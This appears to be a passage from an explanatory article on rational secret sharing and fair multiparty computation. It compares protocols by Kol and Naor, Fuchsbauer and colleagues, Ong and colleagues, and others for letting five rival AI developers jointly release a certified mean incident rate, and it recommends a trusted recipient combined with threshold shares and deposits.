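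To discourage such deals, Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos tell parties to stop if they receive a message outside the official channel, unless they know it came from the malicious party. A malicious developer could therefore end the computation by sending an untraceable email. The theorem also requires that a developer can't learn anything about the result from its own input, even when combined with the malicious party's input. A mean doesn't meet this condition, because E knows from its own 20 escapes that the total is at least 20. The theorem fits better if the developers have already secret-shared a certified total and only need to release it.

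### An objection to cryptographic protocols

The coin protocol and its successors avoid the backward argument by having no known last round. In *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information*, Kol and Naor object that the versions built on ordinary cryptography do have a known last round. Each developer could try one possible decryption key during every attempt, so after as many attempts as there are keys, it must have found the right one and can recover the result alone. Nobody has a reason to send anything after that, so the backward argument starts from that point.

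With a 128-bit key, that attempt would be number 3.4 × 10³⁸. At ten attempts a second, the developers would reach it after about 10³⁰ years, while a typical run needs only a few attempts. No company would withhold its share for this reason. But the objection is a fair criticism of the proofs. Anyone who accepts the backward argument for a limit of 1,000 rounds can't reject it merely because the limit is larger.

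Kol and Naor's remedy is a form of encryption with two kinds of public key. Messages encrypted with a "meaningful" key can be decrypted, but a "meaningless" key destroys the message, so no amount of computing power can recover it. Fake attempts use meaningless keys. The developers discover which kind of key they used only when they combine their shares of the random seed that produced it. The protocol also withstands any coalition too small to recover the secret from its own shares.

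In an earlier paper, Kol and Naor describe a scheme that uses no cryptography. The dealer gives the players shares of different lengths, and nobody can predict which attempt will be the last because nobody knows how long the others' shares are. The lengths must have no upper limit, because Kol and Naor prove that two players with shares from a finite set can't have an exact Nash equilibrium in which both learn the secret. Coalitions of two or more players can defeat the scheme, so it is a poor choice for five companies that already meet.

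### Sending messages over an ordinary network

On the internet, a developer can wait for the others' messages before sending its own. Kol and Naor's protocol allows for this when there are few possible results. Each attempt has a numbered key for every possible total, here 0 to 100. In a real attempt, only the key numbered with the true total is meaningful. The developers open the keys one at a time, with E always sending last. If E sees that key 40 is meaningful and quits, the others infer that the total is 40.

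The number of messages grows with the number of possible results. With 101 possible totals and *β* = 0.15, five developers would need roughly 3,400 messages (101 × 5/0.15) to open the keys. A yes-or-no question would need about 67.

However, E can exploit the same rule to mislead the others. If it quits at key 20, they conclude that the total is 20 and the mean is 4. E doesn't learn the true total either, so Kol and Naor dismiss the attack because every party wants above all to learn. But E might give up the result if customers and regulators then saw a mean of 4. Asharov and Lindell show that, without simultaneous messages, designers can rule out such attacks only if they know how much a party would gain from misleading the others. The numbered keys are therefore a bad choice for a published incident rate.

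Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, take a different approach. Nobody learns that an attempt was real until the next one. Suppose A and E again have a total of 22, and an initial secure computation has secretly chosen attempt 3 as the real one. It gives E the total plus the mask that A will send in attempt 3, which is 71. E therefore holds 93. Working modulo 101, E subtracts each mask as it arrives:

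| Attempt | Mask from A | E's candidate for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 85 |
| 3 | 71 | 22 |
| 4 | 90 | 3 |

A does the same with masks from E. In attempt 4, the messages also reveal that attempt 3 was real. By then, E has already sent its mask for attempt 3, so A can recover the total too. If E had quit earlier, it would probably have ended up with a wrong number. The limit on *β* is almost the same as in Gordon and Katz's protocol, and the delay adds only one attempt.

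The protocol needs neither broadcast nor simultaneous messages, and Fuchsbauer and colleagues adapt it to networks where messages can take any amount of time to arrive. It also withstands any coalition with too few shares to recover the secret. At each point, a party has only one valid message to send, so it can't use its choice of message to secretly signal a partner.

The protocol's main weakness is that it requires the parties to know nothing about the secret beforehand. E knows that the total can't be 3, since its own rate is 20. In the full pool of five, suppose E is confident that the total lies between 35 and 45. A fake candidate falls in that range 11 times in 101, while the real one always does. With *β* = 0.15, a candidate in the range has a 62 per cent chance of being real. Quitting is then worth at least 0.62 × 5 = 3.1 to E, compared with 1 for continuing.

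In this example, *β* would have to be below about 0.027, which means 38 attempts or more on average. If a developer could recognise the true total on sight, no value of *β* would stop it from quitting as soon as the total appeared. Fuchsbauer and colleagues note that this problem is unavoidable when messages aren't simultaneous. A designer would therefore need to know both what the developers want and how well they can guess the total.

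### Relying on a few honest parties

A developer that runs the standard software unmodified counts as honest, even if it does so out of laziness. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) uses a few such parties to give the rest a reason to cooperate. If recovering the secret takes *t* shares, the first *t* − 1 parties send theirs, and the others send theirs only if all of the first group did. A self-interested party in the first group will then cooperate if it thinks the second group probably contains someone honest.

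The protocol takes two rounds over an ordinary broadcast channel, with no fake attempts. Apart from a tiny chance of forged shares, it fails only if nobody in the second group is honest. If *m* of the *n* parties are honest on average, the probability of this is at most

(1 − *m*/*n*)^(*n* − *t* + 1).

With 101 parties, a threshold of 51 and ten honest parties on average, the chance of failure is about 0.5 per cent. With five developers, a threshold of three and one honest developer on average, it is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. By the same formula, the chance of failure for five developers falls to 0.1 per cent only if each has a 90 per cent chance of being honest. In that case, an honest majority is almost certain, and the developers hardly need the protocol. Ong and colleagues' idea suits something the size of the Boston study much better. They also leave resistance to coalitions for future work.

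### When developers would rather guess

None of these protocols helps if the parties wouldn't want to compute the result even with a trusted centre. Groce and Katz show that fair computation is possible for any function and any payoffs as long as the parties would have a strict incentive to compute the function with a trusted centre. This is encouraging for two-party pools, where complete fairness is impossible in general if a party may be malicious.

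The condition can fail for questions with easily guessed answers. Suppose two developers want to know whether their combined rate is above some limit, and each thinks yes and no are equally likely. If they guess independently instead of computing the answer, each has a 1/4 chance of being the only one who is right, and there is a 1/4 chance that both are. If being the only one with the right answer is worth 5 and sharing it is worth 1, guessing is worth 5/4 + 1/4 = 1.5 to each developer, more than the 1 they would each get by computing the answer together. If being the only one with the right answer is worth 1.25, guessing is worth about 0.56, and computing together is better.

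If a total has 101 equally likely values, guessing it has an expected payoff of only about 0.05, even when a correct guess has a payoff of 5. A yes-or-no question about a threshold is safer than a total when developers might lie about their inputs, but it gives fierce rivals less reason to cooperate. This is another reason it is better to certify the inputs and compute a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

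### Giving an outsider the last message

Developers can avoid the release problem by sending their shares to **servers run by non-competitors**. Like the Boston employers, the developers then have no last message to withhold, and the pool can pay the operators to deliver the result. The main risk is that the operators will collude or their servers will fail. If the computation needs all three of its servers and each has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time. If any two are enough, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but any two operators could also collude to read every input.

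An **honest majority** can also guarantee delivery, without involving outsiders. If any three of the five developers can finish the computation, the other two can't block it by stopping. Ong and colleagues note that more than two-thirds of the parties must be honest if the others may send false shares. That means four of the five developers, or three if signatures or commitments expose false shares. But as described earlier, the guarantee relies on competitors following the protocol, and any three who collude can usually read the other two's inputs.

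A **trusted recipient** needs to do much less. Each developer sends its partial sum privately to an organisation such as a university, which adds the five together and publishes the total. If E withholds its 82, the recipient can't compute the total, and neither can E, because E never sees the others' partial sums. With the earlier payoffs, if everyone else sends, E gets 1 by sending and 0 by withholding. If anyone else withholds, E gets 0 either way. Sending therefore weakly dominates withholding, the reverse of the result when developers send their partial sums to one another.

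The recipient learns the total but not the individual rates. After announcing the total, the recipient can forward all five partial sums so that the developers can check the result against their commitments. The recipient could still give E the result early and then publish nothing, so it should have no stake in the outcome. The recipient could also make any of the earlier protocols simultaneous by holding all the messages until the last one arrives, but having it release the total would be simpler.

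With **deposits**, a developer loses money if it stops, so Halpern and Teague's impossibility theorem no longer applies. If E values everyone learning the total at $1 million and learning it alone at $5 million, a deposit of more than $4 million is enough to make E send its partial sum. The developers can then use a fixed deadline and a single attempt, and they don't need to send at the same moment. The $20 million deposit suggested earlier for false inputs could also cover a missing partial sum.

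A developer that strongly dislikes its rivals learning the result must post a larger deposit. If D values the result at 10 and loses 3 for each of its four rivals that learns it, D gets 10 when it alone learns and −2 when everyone does, so the deposit must exceed 12. If a trusted recipient prevents D from learning alone, a deposit of just over 2 is enough to stop D from blocking the result.

The contract must say how to establish who stopped. A public record of messages received before the deadline would usually settle this, but it wouldn't show whether a missing message was due to a deliberate refusal or a network failure. With a $4 million deposit, a 1 per cent chance of an accidental failure costs a developer $40,000 on average, so the deadline should leave a day or two for resending. Some blockchain schemes enforce deposits automatically, but five companies could simply use a bank. *Rational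 Threshold Cryptosystems* criticises one blockchain scheme, the random-number generator Randao, for needing too much interaction with the Ethereum blockchain and scaling badly with more participants.

### Which method to use

The table assumes that the developers have certified their inputs.

| Method | Number of developers | Collusion it withstands | Network | What the designer must know about payoffs | Outside help |
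|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends at once | Any | Not an issue if nobody minds rivals knowing | Ordinary | That nobody minds rivals knowing | None |
| Trusted recipient | Any | Any group with too few shares to recover the result | Ordinary | That everyone wants the result, unless there are spare shares | One organisation |
| Outside servers | Any | Any group of developers, but not too many servers | Ordinary | Nothing | Two or more organisations |
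| Deposits | Any | Depends on the size of the deposits | Ordinary, with a deadline | The most a developer could gain by stopping | A bank or similar |
| Fake attempts with spare shares (Abraham and colleagues) | At least three | Fewer than half the developers | Simultaneous | Almost nothing | None |
| Fake attempts without spare shares (Gordon and Katz) | Two or more | One developer, or all but one in Abraham and colleagues' version | Simultaneous | The highest value of learning alone | None |
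| Delayed signal (Fuchsbauer and colleagues) | Two or more | Any group with too few shares to recover the result | Ordinary | The highest value of learning alone, and how well developers can guess | None |
| Honest minority (Ong and colleagues) | Many | Not established | Ordinary broadcast | That developers want the result enough | None, but some developers must be honest |

A trusted recipient is probably the best choice for the five developers' mean incident rate. The developers already need outsiders to certify their inputs, and a university could receive five numbers once a year at little extra cost. If the university should not publish the mean immediately, it can send the mean to the contributors first.

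The developers should also make sure that E can't block the result alone. After the ordinary additive computation, each developer splits its partial sum into five Shamir shares, any four of which are enough to recover it. It keeps one share and gives one to each of the others. Each developer then adds up the five shares it holds and sends the answer to the recipient, who can compute the total of 40 from any four answers. If E refuses to split its partial sum, nobody has learned anything yet, so the others can exclude it and start again. If E splits its partial sum but then withholds its answer, the recipient can use the other four.

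This arrangement separates the number of developers needed to release the result from the number who could read an input. Even if the release threshold were three and A, B and C colluded, they could learn only the total, which the recipient is about to announce anyway. With a threshold of four, two developers could still block the result, so a modest deposit is worth adding.

If the developers couldn't agree on a recipient, they could rely on deposits alone or try Abraham and colleagues' protocol with a threshold of three. That protocol needs almost no information about the developers' payoffs and would take two attempts on average, but someone would have to arrange simultaneous messages.
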